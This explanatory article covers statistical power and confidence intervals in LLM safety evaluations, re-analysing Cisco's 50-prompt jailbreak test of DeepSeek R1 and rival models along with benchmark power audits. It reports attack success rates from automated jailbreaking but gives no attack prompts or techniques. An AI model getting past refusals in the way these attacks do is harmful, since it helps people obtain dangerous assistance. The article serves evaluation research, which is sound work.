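# Statistical power and significance in LLM safety experiments with few prompts per condition

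## What a harmful-compliance rate is and why it varies by chance

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or instructions for building a weapon. To measure how firmly a model refuses, researchers send it a list of such requests and count how many it carries out. The share it carries out is the harmful-compliance rate, usually called the attack success rate when the researchers also use a technique meant to get past the refusals. Most experiments then compare the rate across conditions. A condition is one setting of whatever the experiment varies, such as the model version, the framing of the request, or the number of examples in the prompt. The difficulty is telling whether a gap between conditions reflects a real difference or chance.

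The commonly used public sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), which cites published evaluations that ran on subsets of 159, 100, 50 and even 40. Often the model answers each prompt just once per condition (one run), and a judge, either a person or a second language model, labels the answer as compliance or refusal. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) used this kind of design with 400 harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench, near the upper end of the range. Six models answered each request once, and a language model judged the answers. Readers usually see only one percentage per model.

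### Twenty prompts and a true rate of 20%

Suppose a researcher gives 20 harmful prompts to a model whose true compliance rate is 20%, meaning that it would comply with one in five of an endless supply of such prompts. The number of compliances follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 20 tosses of a biased coin. With n prompts and a true rate p, the expected count is np and the standard deviation, which measures how far counts typically fall from the expected count, is √(np(1−p)). Here the expected count is 4 and the standard deviation is √(20 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 1.8. About 84% of such experiments record between 2 and 6 compliances, so the published rate could easily be 10% or 30% by chance alone.

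If a second condition changes nothing, its count is another draw from the same distribution, and the two counts rarely match. If the draws are independent, the gaps between the counts are distributed as follows.

| Gap between two identical conditions | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| 10 points or more | 55% |
| 15 points or more | 32% |
| 20 points or more | 16% |
| 25 points or more | 7% |
| 30 points or more | 3% |

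So more than half of experiments on a change with no effect would show a difference of ten percentage points or more, which many readers would mistake for a real effect.

Dividing the standard deviation of the count by the number of prompts gives the standard error of the rate, √(p(1−p)/n), here about 9 percentage points. The true rate p is unknown, so researchers use the observed rate instead. The usual 95% confidence interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 4 compliances in 20 prompts, that gives roughly 2% to 38%, though this formula is crude for such small counts and better ones exist. The 95% means that if the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way should contain the true rate. Larger samples narrow the interval slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n. Beyer and colleagues give an example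 with 75 successes in 150 prompts, where the interval still runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

A significance test begins from the null hypothesis, the assumption that the conditions do not differ. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as extreme as the one seen. Suppose the first condition yields 4 compliances in 20 and the second yields 8. An abstract could truthfully say that harmful compliance doubled. Yet if both conditions had a true rate of 20%, a gap at least this large would occur in 16% of experiments. That figure makes the evidence for a difference look stronger than it is, because it assumes a shared rate of 20% when the true rate is unknown and the pooled data suggest one nearer 30%. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for two small counts, does not require assuming a particular rate and gives a p-value of 0.30. By convention, researchers call a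 result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value of 0.30 is not the probability that the two conditions are the same, because the calculation already assumes that they are.

A test can produce a false positive, by finding a difference where none exists, or a false negative, by missing a real one. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose a researcher with 20 prompts per condition reports a difference only when the two counts are at least 6 apart, or 30 percentage points. If both true rates are 20%, this rule produces a false positive in about 3% of experiments, which is reasonably strict. But if the second condition doubles the true rate to 40%, the rule detects the change only about 30% of the time. Failing to detect a difference therefore doesn't show that the framing had no effect. The experiments that do detect the change also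 overestimate it, because the rule requires a gap of at least 30 points and the true gap is only 20.

### Where the luck comes from

The binomial calculation lumps together several kinds of chance, and it leaves one out altogether. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the first two. He writes the score on question i as sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ. In a safety experiment, xᵢ is the probability that the model complies with prompt i, averaged over endless runs, and εᵢ is the accident of the particular answer that it happened to give. The variance (the squared standard error) of the average score is then

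(Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]) / n,

where Var(x) reflects how much prompts differ from one another, σᵢ² is the variance of a single answer to prompt i, and E takes its average over prompts. The first term comes from the choice of prompts and the second from the randomness of the answers.

Two imaginary models show why the split matters. Model A has a 20% chance of complying with any harmful prompt. Model B always complies with a fifth of harmful prompts and always refuses the rest. Both have a true rate of 20%, and on 20 freshly chosen prompts, asked once each, their counts vary equally, with the standard deviation of 1.8 computed above. Over repeated runs of the same 20 prompts, A's count still varies by that much, but B's stays the same. Real models lie somewhere between, since the same prompt can draw a refusal in one run and compliance in the next, as *The Instability of Safety* (2025) documents.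 Miller calculates that if the probabilities of compliance are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, prompt choice accounts for a third of the variance and answer randomness for two thirds.

The 55% figure therefore holds only when each condition gets its own fresh prompts or when the model behaves like A. If the experiment reuses the same prompts and the model behaves like B, two identical conditions give identical counts. This is why a paired design, which compares each prompt with itself across conditions, is attractive.

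Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero merely to remove the second kind of chance. (Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word; at zero it always takes the most likely one.) In his example, a true/false test with evenly spread probabilities, temperature zero rounds every probability to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. The average can also shift. If a single word decided between refusal and compliance, Model A at temperature zero would refuse everything, and its measured rate would fall from 20% to 0%. A researcher who saw only that result could not tell A from a model that is actually safe.

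The binomial calculation omits variation due to the judge. Zhang kept the models' answers and the judge model fixed and varied only the wording of the judge's instructions, using 12 versions meant to share one definition of harm. The measured rate for one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. With 400 prompts, the binomial standard error at such rates is only about two percentage points, so an interval based on it would have missed most of this variation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a compatible result using a different method. In a safety test of 141 answers, differences among three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements over particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Those shares are specific to those judges and answers, and neither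 study establishes which judge is right. Extra prompts do not correct a judge that is too strict or too lenient overall. Judge error affects a comparison between conditions less if the same judge labels both and errs equally on each, but researchers need to check that the errors are equal.

### These prompts, or prompts like these

The choice of prompts is a source of chance variation only if the researcher wants to draw conclusions beyond the prompts tested. If the claim is that the new version complied with fewer of the 50 test prompts, the only uncertainty is in the model's answers and the judge's scoring. A claim that the new version is safer also covers future requests, so the 50 prompts are a sample, and a different sample could have given a different result.

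Miller's paper appears to be the first full statement of the second view for language-model tests, although the report on Meta's Llama 3 models had already included simple confidence intervals. Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" and aims to estimate the average score over that whole population. Anthropic's summary of the paper for a wider audience, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), calls this population a "question universe". *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a wider confidence interval because the interval has to allow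 for the selection of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a particular benchmark while the evidence for a difference beyond it remains inconclusive, and NIST notes that this happens for some pairs of models on a science benchmark. The ordinary standard error, calculated from one score per question, is suitable for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

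A confidence interval for a harmful-compliance rate treats the prompts as random draws from an infinite population, but safety researchers seldom choose prompts at random. They write them, borrow them from older sets, or pick out the harder ones. Beyer and colleagues complain that many papers document the selection poorly or not at all, and point out that widely used sets consist mainly of short, repetitive English requests. An interval computed from such a set describes, at best, more prompts of the same kind by similar authors. It doesn't cover requests in other languages or long conversations. This is a good reason not to read too much into the interval, but not a reason to leave it out. Poor selection adds error on top of sampling error, so a result that is uncertain even if we assume random draws is no more secure as a general claim without that assumption.

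### How seldom anyone reports the uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the best count of current practice. Its 29 expert reviewers coded 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences, from 2018 to 2024 for the machine-learning conferences and from 2020 to 2024 for the language-processing ones. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Random sampling of test items would best support the population view, but only 17.1% used it at all, and 7.0% used it exclusively.

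The review covers benchmarks on every topic, of which 8.1% concern alignment. It includes papers that introduce a benchmark but not the far larger number that use one, and it leaves out reports that companies publish without peer review. The 16% figure is therefore not an estimate for safety experiments specifically. The evidence on those is less systematic but consistent with this figure. Beyer and colleagues, who looked specifically at safety evaluations, write that papers rarely report uncertainty.

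Even when a chart shows error bars, readers need to know what they represent. A bar may extend one standard error either side of the rate, or it may mark a 95% confidence interval, which is about twice as long. Under the usual normal approximation, the shorter bar captures the true value only about 68% of the time. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, collected examples of how AI developers report uncertainty. Scale AI's leaderboard labels its plus-or-minus figure only as a "range". Anthropic said some of its bars came from bootstrap sampling (repeated redrawing from the data) but didn't state whether they showed standard errors or confidence intervals. The evaluation group METR was the only organisation he found that plotted 95% intervals and labelled them.

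The earlier results, 4 compliances in 20 and 8 in 20, show why readers need to know what a chart's error bars represent. Bars of one standard error run from 11.1% to 28.9% for the first condition and from 29.0% to 51.0% for the second. These bars narrowly avoid overlapping, so the chart seems to show that the second condition is more dangerous. The 95% intervals, calculated from the same counts with the same simple formula, run from about 2% to 38% and from about 19% to 61%, overlapping across about half their length. Fisher's test gives p = 0.30 whichever bars are drawn.

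Checking whether error bars overlap is a poor way to tell whether two conditions differ, even when the bars are labelled correctly. Arawjo notes that two 95% intervals that only just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, so intervals can overlap slightly while the difference is still significant. The reader needs an interval for the difference itself, not a separate interval for each rate.

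## Fifty prompts per model: Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that seemed to rival the best American models at a fraction of their training cost. The networking company Cisco published a safety test of it on 31 January. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench's 400 and ran an automatic jailbreaking algorithm, a program that looks for a way past the model's refusals, on each. They set the temperature to zero, detected refusals with software and had people verify the jailbreaks. The attack succeeded on all 50 prompts with R1. Dyos reported in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (2025) that it succeeded on 26% with OpenAI's o1-preview.

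Cisco charted the attack success rates for four more models, and press reports disagree on one of them. ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* gives 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 86% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 64% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 26% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The trade publication Capacity gives 36% for Claude, and SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* puts the four models between 36% and 96%. The 36% is almost certainly right. ITPro also reports that the attack on Claude succeeded on 87.5% of cybercrime prompts and on an average of 26.24% in the other categories. Those figures almost exactly match 7 successes in 8 prompts and 11 in 42, which add up to 18 in 50, or 36%.

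Cisco has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI Defense, a security product for AI systems, and its summary recommends that companies use third-party guardrails. That is no reason to doubt the counts, but it may help explain why the summary contrasts R1 "starkly" with its five rivals, even though most of the attacks also succeeded against three of them. The models tested are now outdated. In May 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on a newer Cisco study in which single-message attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 only 2.7% of the time. The 2025 test is still a good exercise because it produced a count of 50 out of 50, for which the usual confidence interval formula doesn't work.

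### An interval with no width

In the usual formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1−p̂)/n), R1's observed attack success rate p̂ is 1, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Taken literally, this means R1 can never resist the attack. Three successful attacks out of three would give the same interval, because the formula estimates uncertainty from the variation within the sample, and there is no variation when every attack succeeds.

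Llama's result causes a different problem. With 48 successes in 50, the formula gives an interval of 90.6% to 101.4%, whose upper limit is impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Position* that the interval crosses 0% or 100% whenever the share of the rarer outcome is below 1/(1 + n/z²), where n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96. For 50 prompts the threshold is 7.1%, so this happens whenever the rarer outcome occurs one, two or three times.

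These faults can make the interval misleading. Suppose an attack's true success rate against some model is 98%. The chance that it succeeds on all 50 prompts is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, and every experiment with that result gives an interval of zero width that misses the true rate. The method's coverage, the share of experiments in which its interval contains the true rate, is therefore about 64% in this case instead of the stated 95%.

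### Three intervals that survive 50 out of 50

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but uses it differently. The usual formula computes the standard error from the observed rate. Wilson's method considers each possible true rate θ in turn and computes the standard error that θ itself would imply. It keeps every θ that lies within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed rate:

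|p̂ − θ| ≤ z√(θ(1−θ)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ, and its two solutions are the limits:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

When p̂ is 1, the lower limit reduces to n/(n + z²). For R1 that is 50/53.84, or 92.9%, and the upper limit is 100%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval (1934) drops the normal approximation and works from the binomial distribution. With k successes in n prompts, its lower limit is the true rate at which k or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%. Its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%. In closed form the limits are

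B(0.025; k, n−k+1) and B(0.975; k+1, n−k),

where B(q; a, b) is the point below which a share q of the beta distribution with parameters a and b lies. (Beta distributions are a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1.) If every prompt succeeds, the upper limit is 100% by convention and the lower limit solves θ⁵⁰ = 0.025, which again gives 92.9%.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution describing the analyst's beliefs about the rate before the test, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. If the prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the posterior is Beta(1+k, 1+n−k). Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves a 95% credible interval. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval, which is what many readers wrongly believe about a confidence interval. For R1, the posterior is Beta(51, 1) and the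 interval runs from 93.0% to 99.95%. The interval excludes the 100% rate that Cisco observed because the method always cuts 2.5% from the upper end. An analyst who needs only a lower bound can cut the whole 5% from the lower end, which gives 94.3%.

| Method | R1 (50 of 50) | o1-preview (13 of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 100% to 100% | 13.8% to 38.2% |
| Wilson | 92.9% to 100% | 15.9% to 39.6% |
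| Clopper-Pearson | 92.9% to 100% | 14.6% to 40.3% |
| Beta posterior | 93.0% to 99.95% | 15.9% to 39.6% |

For o1-preview, the methods differ by a point or two, which matters little when the interval is more than 20 points wide. The Wilson intervals for the remaining models are 86.5% to 98.9% for Llama, 73.8% to 93.0% for GPT-4o, 50.1% to 75.9% for Gemini and 24.1% to 49.9% for Claude. Breaking the results down by type of harm leaves much less data for each estimate. Claude's 87.5% for cybercrime probably comes from 7 successes in 8, which would give a Wilson interval of 53% to 98%.

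All of these ranges are for one attack. Cisco counts a prompt as a success if the algorithm found a jailbreak for it, so a longer or better search could raise the rates. The rates also don't measure how often a model complies with a plain harmful request. Cisco's phrase "most conservative setting" refers to temperature, which controls only the randomness of the wording and doesn't make the test stricter. ITPro misread the phrase as meaning that the models would follow their safety rules as closely as possible.

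### Zero refusals, and the rule of three

R1 resisted 0 of the 50 attacks. Safety researchers more often see a zero of the opposite kind, where a model complies with none of the harmful prompts. There is a quick way to judge how reassuring that result is.

If the true rate of some event is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent prompts is (1−r)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a zero is the one that makes this chance 5%:

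(1−r)ⁿ = 0.05, so n·ln(1−r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small r, ln(1−r) is close to −r, so r ≈ 3/n. This approximate 95% upper bound on the true rate after zero events in n trials is called the rule of three. For R1 it gives 6% (the exact answer is 5.8%), so the attack might still fail on up to about one similar prompt in 17. The bound is slightly lower than the 7.1% from the Clopper-Pearson interval because it puts the whole 5% error probability on one side.

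A model that refuses all 50 prompts in a test could likewise have a true compliance rate of up to 6%. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, a researcher needs about 300 prompts with no compliances, and for a rate below 0.1%, about 3,000. If a model refused all 400 prompts in HarmBench, the upper bound would still be 0.75%. The rule also assumes that the judge catches every compliance, but a judge that misses one in five can miss all of them when there are only a few.

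Cisco drew its prompts at random from a known list, which few safety experiments do. This allows a firmer conclusion about the list itself. If the attack on R1 would have failed on 22 of HarmBench's 400 prompts, the chance that a random 50 would include none of those 22 is just under 5%. So, with 95% confidence, the attack would have worked on at least 379 of the 400, or nearly 95%, provided that repeating it on the same prompt always gives the same result. Temperature zero makes that more plausible for R1's answers, but the attack may have random steps of its own. The conclusion applies only to HarmBench's prompts.

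### Is the usual formula ever good enough?

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova tested the competing intervals by simulation. They drew 100 true rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 data sets in all. They then computed intervals for every data set by each method, at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%. Because they knew the true rates, they could count how often each method's intervals contained them. They ran the simulation five times with different random numbers.

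Intervals from the usual formula contained the true rate less often than stated, and so did those from the bootstrap, which redraws the data many times and reads an interval off the results. Redrawing from 50 successes can only produce 50 successes, so the bootstrap also gives R1 an interval of zero width. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage even in small samples. Clopper-Pearson intervals were conservative, meaning wider than necessary. At 100 questions, the usual formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. A method that worked properly would miss about as often if an analyst used 1.78 in place of 1.96.

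The 92.5% is an average over all true rates, and coverage is worst near 0% and 100%. With 100 prompts, the usual formula has an acceptable coverage of 94% at a true rate of 50%, but about 87% at a true rate of 98%. Safety results are often near one end, because models refuse nearly everything without an attack and sometimes comply with nearly everything under a strong one. With 50 prompts and a true rate of 98%, Wilson's interval also has only 92% coverage, compared with 98% for Clopper-Pearson. Clopper-Pearson is the better choice for researchers who need guaranteed coverage at every true rate, though its intervals are wider.

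Real models' true rates may not be spread evenly from 0 to 1, so Bowyer and colleagues reran the simulation with rates clustered high, low and in the middle, and with fixed rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. The Bayesian intervals were too wide when the clustering did not match the even prior, though this faded with more data. The usual formula did no better overall than before.

Bowyer and colleagues are partly criticising Miller, who recommends standard errors from the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations follow a roughly normal distribution. Miller states that the theorem requires a large number of questions, and he suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. Anthropic's summary of his advice refers to tests with "hundreds or thousands" of questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual formula for tests with thousands of questions, but they and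 Miller disagree about smaller ones, since heVS applies it to a coding test with 164 questions in one of his illustrations. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* defines small samples as fewer than 30, and the simulation at 100 suggests that this threshold is too low.

Bowyer and colleagues rightly decline to name a sample size at which the formula becomes safe, because the count of the rarer outcome is often a better guide than the number of prompts. With 1,000 prompts and 200 compliances, the usual formula gives 17.5% to 22.5% and Wilson's gives 17.6% to 22.6%. With 1,000 prompts and no compliances, the usual interval still has no width, while Wilson's runs from 0% to 0.4%. Miller's approach is more flexible, since the same normal theory extends to partial scores, related groups of questions and differences between models on shared questions. That flexibility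 doesn't help with a single rate computed from yes-or-no labels, and Wilson's interval is no harder to compute.

Some recent safety papers have adopted the Wilson interval. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of how randomness affects jailbreak results, reports one for every attack success rate, explaining that such rates often lie near 0 or 1. *AgentCIScope* (2026) uses it for the rate at which AI agents leak private information over 936 tasks. With that many tasks, the choice of method makes little difference unless the rate is near 0 or 1.

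### R1 against Llama and o1-preview

Most readers of Cisco's results wanted to know whether R1 was worse than its rivals. The rates of 100% and 96% correspond to 50 successes in 50 prompts and 48 in 50, which Fisher's exact test can compare without approximation.

The test treats the combined totals for R1 and Llama, 98 successful attacks and 2 failures, as fixed. If the choice of model made no difference, every way of splitting those 100 results into two groups of 50 would be equally likely. The chance that both failures land in Llama's group is then 50/100 × 49/99, or 24.7%. Both failures landing in R1's group would be just as extreme, and adding that chance gives p = 0.49. The models presumably faced the same 50 prompts, and a paired test, which takes this into account, gives p = 0.5. For R1 and o1-preview, the combined totals are 63 successes and 37 failures. The chance that all 37 failures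 fall in one particular group is about 1 in 10¹⁶, so the p-value is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

A p-value doesn't give the size of a difference, for which an interval is more useful. Robert Newcombe's method of 1998 builds one from the two Wilson intervals. Write p₁ and p₂ for the observed rates, l₁ and u₁ for the Wilson limits of the first, and l₂ and u₂ for those of the second. The limits for the difference are

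lower: (p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper: (p₁ − p₂) + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

The lower limit is how small the difference could be, so it combines how far the first rate could fall with how far the second could rise. The upper limit combines how far the first could rise with how far the second could fall. For R1 against Llama, R1 could fall by 100 − 92.9 = 7.1 points and Llama could rise by 98.9 − 96 = 2.9 points. The square root of the sum of their squares is 7.7 points, so the lower limit is 4 − 7.7 = −3.7 points. The upper limit is 13.5 points.

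| Comparison | Difference | Newcombe 95% interval | Fisher p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and Llama 3.1 405B | 4 points | −3.7 to 13.5 points | 0.49 |
| R1 and GPT-4o | 14 points | 4.0 to 26.2 points | 0.012 |
| R1 and o1-preview | 74 points | 58.7 to 84.1 points | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The usual formula gives a range of −1.4 to 9.4 points for the gap between R1 and Llama, which is too narrow because R1 contributes nothing to the standard error. Bowyer and colleagues call the Newcombe interval harder to implement and prefer to simulate the difference from the two Beta posteriors, but the interval takes only a line of arithmetic once the Wilson limits are known. They also warn that Fisher's test tends to be conservative in small samples, producing fewer false positives than the stated 5% and missing more real differences.

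In a Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior for each model, the probability that R1's true rate is higher than Llama's is 88%. This is compatible with the p-value of 0.49, which is calculated on the assumption that the models do not differ. R1 is probably the easier of the two to break, but Llama could still be a few percentage points worse. The data rule out that possibility for o1-preview. Cisco's claim that R1 contrasts starkly with other leading models therefore holds for o1-preview but not for Llama.

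### More prompts cannot test a claim about training

Cisco's summary also suggests that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The methods it lists are reinforcement learning (training by reward), chain-of-thought self-evaluation (having the model check its own written reasoning) and distillation (training a small model on the output of a large one). ITPro pointed out at the time that no direct evidence linked these methods to the result.

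The 50 prompts are a sample of harmful requests, so they support conclusions about how R1 responds to such requests, and another 350 would make those conclusions more precise. A claim about a training method needs a sample of models instead. Cisco tested one model trained DeepSeek's way and five others, so the comparison has one observation on one side and five on the other, however many prompts each model answers.

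If the training method had no effect on safety and R1's rank were a matter of luck, R1 would still have come last out of six with a probability of 1 in 6, or 17%. A ranking test with this design therefore can't produce a p-value below 0.17, even if attacks had succeeded 100% of the time against R1 and 0% of the time against the other five models. With three cheaply trained models and three others, the chance that the cheaply trained models would take the three worst places by luck is 1 in 20. With four of each, the chance that they would take the four worst places is 1 in 70.

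The five other models' rates also vary far more than prompt sampling can explain. They range from 26% to 96%, with a standard deviation of about 30 points, whereas the standard error from sampling 50 prompts is at most about 7 points. A rough t-test of whether R1 stands out from a group this varied gives a p-value of 0.31. Using 50,000 prompts instead of 50 would nearly eliminate the sampling error but not the differences between models. Llama's result weakens Cisco's suggestion about DeepSeek's training methods, because Meta did not train Llama that way and nearly all the attacks on it succeeded too.

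Even a large sample of models would not establish the cause if the cheaply trained ones also differed from the rest in other ways. DeepSeek may have put less work into teaching R1 to refuse, which would produce the same 50 out of 50 with any training budget. A better design would train each of several base models with and without the method in question, keeping the safety training the same.

Cisco's 2026 study of 15 closed models included something close to such a comparison. With the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast switched on, the success rate of attacks spread over several messages was 44.83 points lower than with it off, under an otherwise identical evaluation. The developer and model family are the same in both conditions, so they cannot explain the gap. The result is also some evidence against the idea that step-by-step reasoning weakens refusals, though using reasoning when answering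 differs from training with it. A general claim about reasoning would need the same comparison in many models, not just this one.

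## How many prompts it takes to see a change: an audit of eight safety benchmarks

With 50 prompts, Cisco could distinguish R1 from o1-preview, where the gap was 74 points, but not from Llama, where it was 4. Researchers can calculate before a test how large a gap a given number of prompts is likely to show. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, did this for eight public sets of safety questions and found that none is large enough to show reliably that a 1% rate of harm has halved. The July 2026 preprint comes from the research group of apisec, which sells software security testing and may benefit if customers come to doubt fixed lists of prompts. The calculations are simple enough to check, however.

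Kaur simulated two models, one that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and one that gives them to 0.5%. For each benchmark, the simulation drew a random count of harmful answers for each model, using the benchmark's number of prompts, and tested whether the riskier model's rate was significantly higher. Power is the share of 8,000 repetitions in which it was.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Expected harmful answers at 1% and 0.5% | Power |
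|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 2.5 and 1.25 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 4 and 2 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 5.2 and 2.6 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 21 and 10.5 | 59.3% |

Power is low because, with 400 prompts, the two models are expected to differ by only two harmful answers, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size. The same benchmarks have more power when harmful answers are more common. With rates of 8% and 4%, four of the eight reached 80% power, the conventional minimum.

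Kaur's audit is a simulation with assumed harm rates, and no model answered any prompts. The simulated benchmarks differ only in size. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests, which researchers use to find models that refuse too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The percentages therefore describe any comparison with 250, 400, 520 or 2,100 prompts per model, and don't rank the benchmarks by quality.

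### Where the figure of 3,679 prompts comes from

Kaur calculates that 80% power to detect the fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per condition. The figure follows from a short formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true rates under two conditions, δ the gap between them and n the number of prompts in each. If the two sets of answers are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the observed gap is

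SE = √([p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / n).

A two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction, gives a significant result when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed gap would exceed the threshold only half the time. For 80% power the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normally distributed quantity has an 80% chance of landing above a point 0.84 standard errors below its mean. The true gap must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors, and solving for n gives

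n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / δ².

Kaur used a one-sided test, which looks for a change only in a direction chosen in advance and has a lower threshold of 1.645 standard errors. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the bracket is 0.0099 + 0.004975 = 0.014875. This gives n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.014875 / 0.005² = 3,679, so Kaur's figure is correct. A two-sided test needs 4,670 prompts. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many prompts.

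A study with the conventional 80% power will miss one real change in five. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for measuring how much AI helps people do harm, argues that missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so such studies should aim for at least 95% power. Using 95% power replaces 0.84 with 1.645 in the formula and raises the two-sided requirement from 4,670 prompts to about 7,730.

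Kaur's figure is probably too high for most real comparisons because it assumes that each model gets its own prompts, whereas both models usually answer the same list. In the best case, the safer model would comply only with prompts that the riskier one also complied with, so every changed label would favour the safer model. Five such changes would be significant in a one-sided test, since five fair coin tosses have a 3% chance of all landing heads. If one prompt in 200 changed, a researcher would need about 1,340 prompts for an 80% chance of seeing at least five changes. That is far fewer than 3,679, but still more than twice the size of AdvBench.

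### What 10 to 500 prompts can detect

Researchers with a fixed set of prompts can solve the same equation for δ instead. This gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true change that the design has an 80% chance of detecting. The table shows this effect for increases from three base rates, assuming a two-sided test and independent answers.

| Prompts per condition | Rise from 1% | Rise from 10% | Rise from 30% |
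|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 points | 51 points | 53 points |
| 20 | 30 points | 36 points | 41 points |
| 50 | 15 points | 22 points | 27 points |
| 100 | 8.8 points | 15 points | 19 points |
| 500 | 2.7 points | 5.9 points | 8.4 points |

With 20 prompts and a base rate of 10%, the true rate would have to rise to 46% for the test to detect the change reliably. Even with 500 prompts, a base rate of 1% would have to nearly quadruple. An experiment with a few dozen prompts can detect an attack that breaks a model's refusals, but it will usually miss a change of five or ten percentage points.

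Some recent papers report their minimum detectable effects. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of whether emotional stories sway a model's decisions, had 20 runs per condition and an average approval rate of 35.4%. Its formula gives a minimum detectable effect of 42 points for one condition, though the paper prints 44. It could look for effects of about two points only by combining 14,618 runs. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of AI agents whose tools fail without warning, had between 50 and 114 pairs of runs in its control experiments and found no significant differences. It reports minimum detectable effects of 17 to 23 points alongside those results and warns against treating the lack of significance as proof that nothing changed.

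A developer who releases a new model unless a test detects harm has an incentive to run a weak test. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) simulated this release rule for a model checked on 32 categories of task, with 512 observations in each. In one category, the new model was worse than the developer was willing to tolerate, but by a small margin that was hard to detect. The model was still released in 99.7% of trials.

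More answers per prompt can also reduce the minimum detectable effect. In an example from Miller, cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), it fell from 13.2% to 7.5%.

Low power was common in language research before safety testing became widespread. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) studied GLUE, then a leading collection of language-understanding tests. They estimated the smallest improvement over the best existing model that each test could reliably detect, and compared it with the improvements that papers had claimed. MRPC, a test with 1,725 questions, could detect a gain of 1.62 points, but the average claimed gain was 0.63. WNLI, with 147 questions, could detect a gain of 5.26 points, but the average claimed gain was 1.72. They predicted that only 46% of the comparisons they collected had adequate power. This percentage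 is an estimate because most of the papers reported no significance test and Card and colleagues had to predict how often the compared models agreed.

GLUE's test sets were mostly far larger than the usual set of harmful prompts, but the improvements were often below one point. Power depends on the size of the effect as much as on the number of questions, so safety researchers can use fewer prompts only if they are looking for much larger changes. Card and colleagues recommend simulating many experiments with plausible true rates and counting how many are significant, as Kaur later did. This method works even for designs with no simple formula.

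### The fewest harmful answers that count as evidence

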